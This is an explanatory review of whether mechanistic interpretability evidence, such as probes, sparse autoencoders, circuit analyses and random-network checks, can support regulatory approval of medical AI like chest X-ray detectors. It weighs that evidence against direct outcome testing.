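In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that act on a medical model's internals can correct its mistakes. They used 400 short cases, each a message or note about a patient. Doctors judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that the other 256 were harmless. Two language models, Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had to spot the hazards and recommend what to do.

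Steerling caught 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and Qwen caught 65 (45%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this 53-percentage-point difference a "knowledge-action gap" and tried four ways to close it.

Steerling has a concept bottleneck with 33,732 medical concepts, so they changed the scores of the 20 most relevant to each case. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to the levels typical of hazards that Qwen had caught. They also calculated the average difference in activations between hazards that Qwen had caught and ones it had missed, and added this difference to Qwen's internal state, first at layer 22 and then at layer 23. These were the headline results:

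| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept scores (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Added difference, layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Added difference, layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing Steerling's concepts did more harm than good, and changing random concepts had a similar effect. One likely reason is that 99.92% of the concept scores were below 0.01, so the concepts contributed very little to the answer. Models that companies advertise as interpretable by design may therefore list easy-to-read concepts that hardly affect their answers.

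Adding the difference at layer 23 worked best, but Qwen still missed 76% of the hazards it had originally missed. Basu and colleagues calculated the difference from the same cases they tested it on, which should have made the method look better than it was. They also don't report whether the method caused false alarms among the 256 harmless cases.

Basu and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors, rather than assume it does. The experiment supports that advice, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that Qwen contains nearly perfect knowledge that it does not use.

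### Is the gap really 53 points?

The 53-point figure comes from subtracting a sensitivity of 45.1% from an AUC of 98.2%, which are different kinds of measurement. Unlike AUC, sensitivity depends on where the threshold is, so a classifier with the same AUC could have a sensitivity of 45% if its threshold were very strict. Overall accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly and Qwen about 70%, a gap of 26 points.

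Even that gap is partly due to how the researchers scored Qwen's answers. Their software searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With improved software, Qwen's measured sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%. Basu and colleagues calculate the gap by subtraction, so it shrinks from 53 points to 25.

The cases create another problem. One doctor wrote 200 of them for the study, and the other 200 were real messages from patients:

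| Source | Hazards | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a doctor | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A probe could do well just by recognising that doctor's writing, as the pneumonia networks did by recognising the hospital. If it called every case the doctor wrote a hazard and every real message harmless, it would be right about 132 of 144 hazards (91.7%) and 188 of 256 harmless cases (73.4%). Its AUC would be the average of the two, about 0.83, and its accuracy would be 80%, higher than Qwen's.

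Basu and colleagues don't report how well the probe did within each source, but the overall AUC and the case counts put a lower bound on it. An AUC of 0.982 means the probe misordered about 1.8% of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a harmless case, or roughly 660 pairs. The doctor wrote both cases in 8,976 of the pairs. Even if all the errors were among those, the probe would have ranked about 93% of them correctly, so it must have detected more than the source. Only 2,256 pairs consist of two real messages, so the probe's AUC on real messages could be as low as about 0.7. Real messages matter most for a product, and the study includes only 12 real hazards.

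It is also doubtful whether the probe measures Qwen's knowledge. Its AUC was already 0.964 at the first layer, before the network had done most of its processing. A classifier can probably predict the doctors' labels fairly well from the words in a message, such as the names of drugs or symptoms. The probe also learned from those labels, which Qwen never received.

A different measurement gives a much smaller gap. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer care and counted how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision did not follow it. This happened in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. The true gap could be larger, because this method would miss information that a model never writes down. Still, the difference between the two measurements shows how much the size of the gap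 depends on what researchers count as knowledge.

The failure of the sparse autoencoder is weak evidence about such methods in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on 62,662 tokens (words or parts of words), fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. Bouzid and colleagues used 34.7 million tokens for the same number of features. Basu and colleagues' autoencoder also had an average of 1,455 features active for each token, so it was hardly sparse. *PSF-Med* (2026) used an autoencoder of similar size, with about 77 active features per token, on a medical model.

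The exact zeros are suspicious too, because rebuilding a layer's activations from an imperfect autoencoder would normally change at least a few answers. Basu and colleagues saw no corrections or losses, even when they changed random features. They suggest that later layers compensated, but the intervention may also have been too weak or may never have taken effect. A reviewer should ask for a test that rules this out.

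### What a reviewer can learn from these methods

For image classifiers, the most practical use is finding possible shortcuts. A sparse autoencoder can produce a list of features, and a radiologist or an AI model can pick out those unrelated to the disease. The reviewer of the invented detector could then ask for its accuracy on patients with and without heart-monitor leads, for example. The company need not have shown that the detector uses the feature, because the new figures will show whether performance differs.

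If the company removes a feature from the version it plans to sell, and accuracy changes as it did in the invented table, the reviewer can be fairly confident that the detector relies on that feature for those X-rays. Showing that the detector does not rely on something is much harder. The reviewer would want to know how many related features the company removed, whether a probe could still find the information afterwards, and whether the same procedure could detect reliance in a network deliberately trained on drains.

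Large language models are harder to assess because the same feature may behave differently with a different prompt or kind of patient. Researchers can show that a feature affects particular answers, as in the pre-eclampsia case, but they can't yet fully explain to a reviewer how such a model reaches its medical advice. Researchers are also better at finding faults than at fixing them. If a company says it can correct its model's errors by adjusting features, the reviewer should ask how many errors the adjustments fixed on new cases, how many correct answers they made wrong and how many false alarms they added.

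## Checking whether a mechanistic finding can be reproduced

The makers of the invented detector might report that it relies on the edge of the lung and ignores chest drains. Anyone with their network, code and X-rays could rerun the analysis, but getting the same numbers would rule out little more than clerical errors. The reviewer also needs to know whether a second competent analyst would reach the same conclusion from the same network after making different but reasonable choices. Those choices include which X-rays to use, how to switch off a component, how to measure the effect, and how large an effect has to be to count.

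### Measuring disagreement between analysts

Suppose ten analysts examine the detector separately. Seven conclude that it mainly uses the edge of the lung, two say the drain, and one says a text marker on the image. The flip rate is the probability that two analysts picked at random disagree. If *N* is the number of analysts and *n*꜀ the number who reached conclusion *c*, the flip rate is:

F = 1 − Σ꜀ *n*꜀(*n*꜀ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

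There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick a first and a second analyst. Both said lung edge in 7 × 6 = 42 of them, and both said drain in 2 × 1 = 2. The analyst who said text marker agreed with nobody. The two analysts therefore agreed in 44 of the 90 cases and disagreed in 46, so the flip rate is 46/90, or 51%.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) combines this measure with a criterion for whether a company should file such evidence with a regulator. The most common conclusion must account for at least 1 − α of the analyses, where α is the tolerance for disagreement. With a tolerance of 20%, the threshold is 80%. Lung edge accounts for 70% of the analyses, so the company's claim does not meet the criterion.

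The criterion is easy to apply, but it can be lenient. If one of the two analysts who said drain had said lung edge instead, the claim would have passed with a flip rate of 38%. Analysts could also agree on a wrong answer, for example if all ten used the same unrepresentative X-rays. And a company could pass by making a claim too vague to dispute, such as "the detector uses features of the chest", or by allowing very little variation in how analysts work. Mahale's protocol offers some protection by requiring the company to publish the rule that turns an analysis into a claim and to cite a source for every analytic choice it includes.

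### 15,840 analyses of one model

Mahale tried this on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The task was to complete sentences like "After Ana and Ben had lunch, Ben gave the bill to", where the answer is Ana. Interpretability researchers often use this task to test methods for finding circuits.

Mahale ran circuit-finding software with different combinations of seven settings rather than using analysts. The settings included the search method, the way of disabling connections, the measure of success and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from published software, so a competent analyst could have defended it. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement for the technical file that the EU AI Act requires. The statement gave the part of the network where the circuit mostly lay (early, middle or late layers) and the number of components it involved.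 Mahale committed to the analysis plan before the main run.

Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a claim, and two claims picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour came from many components, mostly in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) was that it came from a few components, mostly in late layers. A regulator who received both claims about one product would have to conclude that at least one was wrong or misleading. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

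A standards body might hope to solve this by telling everyone to use the same settings. Standardising the most influential one, the measure of success, helped less than comparing only circuits of equal size:

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All claims | 73.2% |
| Only claims that used the same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Only circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Same size, and the claim states only early, middle or late layers | 27.1% |

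Even the last figure is above the 20% that Mahale had set in advance as the threshold for a serious problem.

The study covers one small model and one non-medical task. Mahale has planned a replication on another small language model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper came out. Under the study's rules, 52.3% of the combinations yielded no circuit, and Mahale discarded them. The losses were uneven, so 52% of the surviving claims came from one of the four measures of success, instead of the intended 25%.

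Mahale compared the circuits the software found with random circuits of the same size. The random circuits had a flip rate of 42.3%, compared with 27.5% for the software's circuits. The software was therefore finding something about the model, but not consistently enough to pass the criterion.

Some of the disagreement also comes from circuits that a reviewer would probably reject. About a third of the claims came from circuits with only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small gave the right answer only about half the time. But larger circuits also led to conflicting claims, with a flip rate of 57% at 2,000 connections. At 5,000 connections and above, every circuit led to the same claim, but this isn't evidence that the finding can be reproduced, because random circuits of that size also all led to a single claim.

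### When several explanations fit equally well

Analysts may disagree because they have too little data or imprecise methods, which more work could fix. A deeper problem is non-identifiability, where even unlimited data of the same kind could not single out one explanation.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. The two procedures always give the same answer, so nobody could tell from the outputs which one the network uses.

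Examining the network's internals did not single out one explanation of how it worked. The researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and on average each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways. They also started with two candidate procedures and searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both procedures.

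When they repeated the exercise on many small networks, none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, which may be somewhat reassuring for medical AI, since medical networks learn harder tasks than XOR. Nobody can check every circuit in a network of realistic size, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

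How much this matters depends on what the company claims. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. If two accounts of the invented detector differ only about which neurons carry the information about the lung's edge, the reviewer can accept either. But if they differ about whether the detector relies on the lung's edge or on a drain, they predict different results for patients without drains, and the reviewer can ask for a test on those patients.

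Imprecise methods cause disagreement as well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard randomly redrew their test examples 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The average was 0.56, equivalent to two circuits of 100 connections sharing 72. Circuits were less stable in a newer model with about a billion parameters than in GPT-2 small. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, equivalent to sharing about 89 connections out of 100. They caution that unstable results don't prove non-identifiability, because better methods might remove some of the instability.

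*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reduced some of this variance with a more principled way of scoring connections, but also found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task. In a test of matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, the circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the sentence pattern. The size of this effect is uncertain, since Méloux and colleagues found an average circuit overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased their prompts.

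The invented detector might similarly use the edge of the lung on sharp images and the drain on blurred ones. An analyst with sharp X-rays and another with blurred ones would then correctly report different mechanisms. A company should therefore say which kinds of images its claim covers.

### Different circuits, same computation

A flip rate could exaggerate the problem if circuits that look different do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that this happens in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied five language models on a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the copied words were, and extracted 75 circuits.

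The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words, but connections the software had found for only one group of words also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the rules. They conclude that the software picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time it runs.

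On this view, Mahale's flip rate would show only which of the interchangeable circuits each analysis happened to pick. Mahale replies by comparing the circuits' answers sentence by sentence. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, but unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would have matched almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015, much lower than it should have been for interchangeable circuits.

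The reply holds for Mahale's circuits, but it doesn't refute Makou and colleagues, who changed only the words and kept the software's settings the same. Mahale changed almost everything, and some combinations produced circuits too small to do the task. Two such circuits can fail on different sentences without this being evidence about how the full model works. Both results can be right if circuits are often interchangeable when analysts use the same settings but often aren't when analysts choose their own.

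Interchangeable circuits would still cause problems in a regulatory file if one analyst wrote "early layers" and another wrote "late layers". A company could avoid this by leaving out where the computation happens, since the reviewer of the invented detector mainly needs to know what the detector responds to. But that may not be enough to make the explanations agree. Mahale also generated statements for people affected by a decision, focusing on the part of the input that mattered. Even with only two possible statements, 39.5% of pairs disagreed, and the most common statement accounted for 72.9%, below the required 80%.

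A claim about the size of an effect, such as how far sensitivity falls when the company removes the drain feature, might be easier to reproduce. An analyst can measure that drop without deciding where a circuit begins and ends, although the choice of feature and the method of removal could still change the result.

### Running the analysis on a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. They left out the correction deliberately, to show how easily the usual methods could produce false findings.

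*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for neural networks, in which researchers scramble the weights, as in the test for heatmaps, and rerun the whole analysis. If the method still finds a "lung-edge mechanism" in the scrambled detector, the finding does not reflect anything the detector learned. In the paper's demonstration, a probe could partly distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of a random language model, evidently because some information about the words survived the random processing.

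The check can take little computation because it doesn't require retraining the network. The company behind the invented detector could scramble its network 20 times and repeat the analysis on each version. If the effect in the real network were the same kind as those in the scrambled ones, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of being the largest, or about 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The company could also scramble only one part of the network to test whether the finding depends on what that part learned.

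Sparse autoencoders particularly need this kind of check. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models with random weights. In many cases, AI-written descriptions predicted when the resulting features would be active about as well as they did for features from trained models. This test missed that features from the random models tended to respond to one particular word, while those from later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

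Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and instead kept part of the autoencoder at or near random values during training. These handicapped autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
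| Editing the model's behaviour through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of this test, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though those designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data.

A convincing label such as "chest drain" therefore proves little. Suppose a partly random autoencoder also produced a "chest drain" feature, and removing it lowered sensitivity as much as removing the company's feature did. The reviewer could still conclude that the detector relies on information about drains, but the company couldn't claim that its autoencoder had found the units in which the network represents drains.

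### An audit that fails on the choice of measure

Peer review doesn't reliably catch these problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) calls for shared standards for auditing mechanistic studies. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same kind of network works. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines.

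An imagined medical study illustrates how an audit can work. In the study, a language model reads short patient descriptions and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers use activation patching and report that certain components do the reasoning. The auditors check the data, repeat part of the experiment with new random seeds and get similar results. They then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent" and didn't compare it with the probability of the alternative.

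Suppose patching a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 30% and "non-urgent" from 40% to 60%, while other words become less likely. "Non-urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent", so the component has not affected the choice between them, though it would seem to favour "urgent" if we looked only at that label's probability. When the auditors in the example compare the two labels directly, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or the opposite effect, and the study fails.

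Repeating the experiment with the same measure would have reproduced the mistake. An independent analyst therefore has to be free to question the company's methods as well as rerun them. Lan and colleagues also warn against treating a checklist as proof that a study is right, since a study can pass every item and still have a fault that nobody thought to list.

### What a reviewer should check, in order

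The reviewer of the invented detector could work through five checks, ordered to save effort. Checking whether the effect also appears in random networks comes before paying a second team to repeat it, because an effect that does appear there isn't worth repeating.

1. Did the company fix its claim and analysis in advance? The claim should be specific enough to fail, such as "removing information about drains lowers sensitivity by less than 2 percentage points". A dated plan should name the X-rays, settings and measure of success, and the company should disclose any later changes.

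2. Did it test the claim by changing the network? A probe or a labelled feature isn't enough. If the claim is about a circuit, the company should keep only the connections it names and disable the rest. Makou and colleagues found that a common shortcut, keeping every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

3. Is the effect larger than in a random baseline? The company should repeat the analysis on scrambled copies of the detector, and compare its chosen circuit or features with random ones of the same size.

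4. Did an independent team reach the same conclusion? The team should use fresh X-rays and its own choice of methods, and run the analysis with a range of defensible settings. It should report the flip rate, the share of the commonest conclusion, and how many analyses produced no result.

5. Did the explanation correctly predict something about new patients? When treatment for a collapsed lung works, the lung expands again, often while the drain is still in place. A detector that uses the edge of the lung should give those patients low scores, and one that uses the drain should keep giving them high scores. The company could commit to a prediction, collect X-rays from patients at hospitals it has not used before, and let the reviewer compare the scores with what it predicted.

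## How much weight to give mechanistic evidence at approval

Suppose the analysis of the hypothetical detector passes every check on reproducibility and still indicates that the network relies on the edge of the lung. The reviewer then has to decide how much this should affect the approval decision. A regulator could adopt one of these rules, or combine some of them:

1. Ignore the analysis and judge the detector only by its results.
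2. Require such an analysis from every applicant.
3. Accept it as support for outcome evidence.
4. Use it to choose which outcome tests to demand.
5. Accept it in place of some outcome evidence when there are too few patients to test.

### Judging a device only by its results

FDA currently comes close to ignoring mechanistic evidence. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) searched the agency's public summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI, one of which is explainability. It found no evidence on any of the six in 24.7% of the summaries, and no summary covered them all. Companies may have given FDA more evidence than they published.

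Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend relying on an algorithm that nobody can see into. They imagine "dose-AI", a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their theory, called computational reliabilism, doctors are justified in believing its results if it is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can establish reliability:

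- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how someone built it
- a record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue that trying to open a black box only moves the problem, because the explanation usually comes from a second algorithm. A doctor who sees its heatmap has no reason to think the heatmap is accurate unless someone can explain the second algorithm too, which would take a third.

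This argument is good against taking a heatmap at face value but weaker against an experiment that changes the network. If sensitivity falls when the company removes the drain feature, and stays the same when it removes random features, the reviewer can rely on that result without understanding how the autoencoder found the feature.

The theory also allows for mechanistic evidence. An experiment on whether the detector's accuracy depends on drains could count as robustness analysis. Durán and Jongsma suggest adding transparency to the indicators of reliability, and their *Response to our reviewers* (2021) confirms that more indicators can be added. A new device has no record of successes and failures, so the other indicators matter more at approval.

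The best argument for ignoring mechanistic evidence altogether is that a convincing but false explanation of a network could then never mislead a regulator. The best objection is that the regulator would also have to ignore unfavourable findings. If a company's own analysis showed that its detector relies on chest drains, a reviewer could hardly approve the detector without asking for more tests. A regulator could ignore only the favourable findings, but companies would then have little reason to look inside their models.

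### Requiring an account of the whole system

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, come closest to supporting a requirement for mechanistic evidence. They argue that most explanation methods answer narrow questions, such as which part of an image influenced one output, but that safety depends on knowing how a system's parts work together, because only that lets experts predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. In their view, testing can't replace this knowledge because there are usually far too many possible inputs.

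Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this mistake. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. An airport scanner with a similar weakness could miss a weapon.

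Kästner and Crook's evidence that such work is possible comes from InceptionV1, an image network. Researchers worked out how it detects curves, which involves more than 50,000 of its parameters, and found that they could describe the algorithm in only a few English sentences. They confirmed this by rebuilding the circuit.

Even so, Kästner and Crook don't propose a requirement for every device. They accept that the work is expensive and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They suggest it "may be reasonable" to require some mechanistic explainability before society adopts technology that is consequential and hard to reverse, partly because the delay would give democratic politics time to respond. The hypothetical detector is consequential, but a regulator can withdraw it, so it may not meet their condition.

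The main objection to requiring mechanistic explanations is that companies could not yet provide them. The InceptionV1 research explained only the network's first five layers. Mahale concludes that circuit evidence, as researchers now produce it, falls short of the standard implied by submitting it to a regulator. Lan and colleagues warn against trusting any system for auditing such evidence before people have tested and refined it in practice. A regulator that demanded full explanations today would have to refuse almost every neural network or accept explanations it couldn't check.

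The CLIP case supports the more modest view that looking inside a model can be valuable because it suggests tests, even if nobody can explain the whole system. Once someone suspects that a model reads labels, for example, they can test this with only a pen and some paper.

### Explanations for doctors and patients

Another reason to require explanations is that doctors may need them in the clinic. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) compares two views. On the Validation View, doctors may use an opaque system's output if the system has passed the usual tests of safety and reliability. On the Explanation View, they also need an explanation of why the system produced that output.

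Holm defends the Explanation View with an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. An opaque program ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can describe the side effects and say that the program is usually right, but can't explain why it ranks this treatment above the others. Holm argues that the patient needs to know why if she and her doctor are supposed to decide together.

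Durán and Jongsma agree that a reliable result doesn't determine what doctors should do. If an algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. But they think the threat to patients' autonomy comes from software that offers no choice. An opaque program could rank several treatments and list their risks, and the patient could still choose according to her own values.

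Holm's argument has little force for the hypothetical detector. A radiologist can look at the X-ray, and a patient with a collapsed lung may have no time for a long discussion. Holm also accepts that validation is sometimes enough. When patients do have to choose, they need an explanation that is faithful to the model. Holm compares explanation methods to the ideal gas law, which simplifies reality but still explains it. However, Holm acknowledges that these methods do not yet meet the standard of validated scientific models.

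### Six conditions instead of an explanation

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that regulators need not wait until someone can explain a model. They accept that knowing how a model works is useful evidence, but consider it a fallacy to make that knowledge the deciding condition for using the model. They argue that it isn't necessary if people can check the model's outputs independently, and isn't sufficient if nobody monitors the model or takes responsibility for it.

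They give two main reasons. First, AI is good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar. In one experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on a complex managerial task it made them 19 percentage points less likely to find a correct solution. A regulator should therefore authorise a particular use of a model rather than the model in general. Second, societies already rely on experts whose minds they can't inspect. They let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, because they rely on training, exams, monitoring, liability and the threat of losing the licence.

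Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions for using an AI system, and rate how well existing institutions meet them in several fields. These are their ratings for medicine, based mainly on FDA's rules and practice:

| Condition | Question | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised purpose? | High |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | High |
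| Monitoring | Would anyone detect failures after release? | Low |
| Accountability | Is a named party responsible? | High |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Medium |
| Revocation | Do triggers and procedures exist for withdrawing the system? | Medium |

For an individual system, an assessor scores each of the six conditions 1 if it is met and documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest score. If the makers of the hypothetical detector met five conditions but had no plan for monitoring it, the average would be 0.83, but the result would be 0, and the regulator would withhold authorisation even with perfect knowledge of the network.

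This would be a strict standard. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 FDA-authorised AI devices, which found that the documents for only 62 (9.0%) included a prospective study for surveillance after release. They say the lack of such a study would block authorisation, so most current devices might fail.

Konrad and colleagues also reply to seven objections:

- To the objection that nobody can restrict a general-purpose model to one field, they reply that regulators can still authorise each use separately.
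- If a field has no way to check outputs, AI should not make consequential decisions there by itself, though it could still advise a named person who is accountable.
- When anyone can download a model, the duties fall on whoever builds it into a medical service.
- A company's internal audit is not enough because it gives patients no way to appeal and sets no trigger for withdrawal.
- The proposal differs from existing frameworks, such as the EU AI Act, because the weakest condition decides the result.
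- To avoid false precision, assessors should publish all six results along with any overall score.
- To the objection that only interpretability can reveal a model's hidden aims, they reply that mechanistic evidence is necessary where it is "the uniquely reliable signal", but not everywhere.

The last reply narrows Konrad and colleagues' disagreement with Kästner and Crook, who present mechanistic work as a complement to testing. The two groups still differ on how to handle untested inputs. Konrad and colleagues rely on monitoring and withdrawal, which work only after the device is in use. If the hypothetical detector missed patients without drains, a hospital might need months to notice the pattern, and some patients would already have been harmed.

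Konrad and colleagues also argue against relying on mechanistic evidence by citing the 53-point "knowledge-action gap" that Basu and colleagues reported. That figure has problems, and the experiment was about correcting errors, whereas a reviewer deciding on approval mainly needs to find them and can send the device back to its makers for repair.

The six conditions don't include a way to weigh evidence either. Konrad and colleagues treat mechanistic evidence as one of four sources, alongside behavioural tests, independent review, and input from experts and affected people, but they don't say how much it should count when the sources conflict or the tests are small. To decide that, the reviewer needs some idea of how often mechanistic evidence is wrong.

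### How much an audit should change the reviewer's mind

Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the hypothetical detector relies on drains. An audit of the network's internals detects such reliance 80% of the time, but also raises a false alarm for 20% of detectors that don't rely on drains. Among 1,000 detectors like this one, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Clean audit | Total |
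|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on drains | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Does not rely on drains | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Of the 620 detectors with a clean audit, 60 rely on drains, so a clean audit lowers the chance that a detector relies on drains from 30% to about 10%. Of the 380 that the audit flags, 240 rely on drains, so a flag raises the chance to about 63%. Both results are informative, but neither is strong enough to decide the application.

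The reviewer could instead ask the company to test the detector on 100 patients with collapsed lungs and no drains. Suppose a detector that relies on drains would catch 60% of these patients, and one that doesn't would catch 90%. The first would catch 60 patients on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. It would catch 80 or more, about four standard deviations above its average, about once in 60,000 tests. The second would almost always catch at least 80.

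A score of at least 80 would therefore lower the reviewer's probability from 30% to less than 1 in 100,000. It would take eight clean audits to lower it as far, and only if their errors were independent, which is unlikely for audits of the same network. The direct test also measures how many patients the detector misses, which the audit does not.

These odds depend on the two assumed sensitivities. A detector that relied partly on drains and caught 75% of patients without drains would still catch at least 80 of the 100 about 15% of the time. The 100 patients would also have to resemble those the device will be used on.

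The case for accepting mechanistic evidence alongside outcome evidence is strongest when the direct test is small, because an audit then adds more support. If the company could find only 20 patients without drains, a detector with 60% sensitivity would catch 16 or more of them about 5% of the time. A score of 16 or more would lower the reviewer's 30% estimate to about 2%, and a clean audit using separate X-rays would then lower it to about 0.6%.

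The error rates of a real audit are much harder to justify. Someone would have to test the method on networks deliberately trained with and without a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three types of post-hoc explanation this way in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know which shortcut to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that highlight important parts of the input could also indicate that a network relied on a shortcut when it didn't.

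The company also chooses what to submit. Suppose it ran five independent analyses with the error rates above and sent the FDA only one that came out clean. A detector that relied on drains would produce at least one clean result 67% of the time. The reviewer's estimate that the detector relies on drains should then fall from 30% to only about 22%, rather than to 10%. For mechanistic evidence to count in a device's favour, the company has to disclose every analysis it ran.

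### Finding out which patients to test

The direct test gives stronger evidence, but someone has to think of checking for drains before it can be run. *Position* makes a similar distinction for sparse autoencoders. On 113 tasks of detecting a concept chosen in advance, classifiers using autoencoder features did no better than those using a language model's own activations. The paper argues that autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that researchers hadn't thought of.

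There are other ways to find a group of patients whom a device fails, such as having a radiologist review its mistakes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contained, without looking inside the networks. Accuracy varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size, sometimes almost twice as much. The paper argues that looking inside a network can even hide such failures, because a network learns to ignore irrelevant variation in images and its activations may not record the variation that causes mistakes.

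Knowing which patients a device fails doesn't always reveal the cause. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that many errors in a group could result from one misleading cue, several, or a lack of useful evidence in the images. If the hypothetical detector did badly on X-rays from portable machines, an experiment on the network could help show whether it was responding to the machine, the patient's position or the poorer image. The company would need to know the cause to fix the detector, but the reviewer could refuse approval without knowing it.

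Methods that start from a detector's mistakes fail if it makes almost none, which could happen if every patient with a collapsed lung in the test data had a drain. Features inside the network could still reveal that the detector relies on drains. Fel and colleagues used the features their AI model had flagged to estimate how the network represents drains, and the result almost matched an estimate based on drain labels.

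Internal evidence is probably the only practical way to choose a test when a shortcut works throughout the available data, nobody would suspect it from looking at the images, and altering the images doesn't expose it. These conditions should rarely all hold for chest X-rays, because radiologists can recognise most of the objects in them. They could hold more often when software uses patterns that people can't see.

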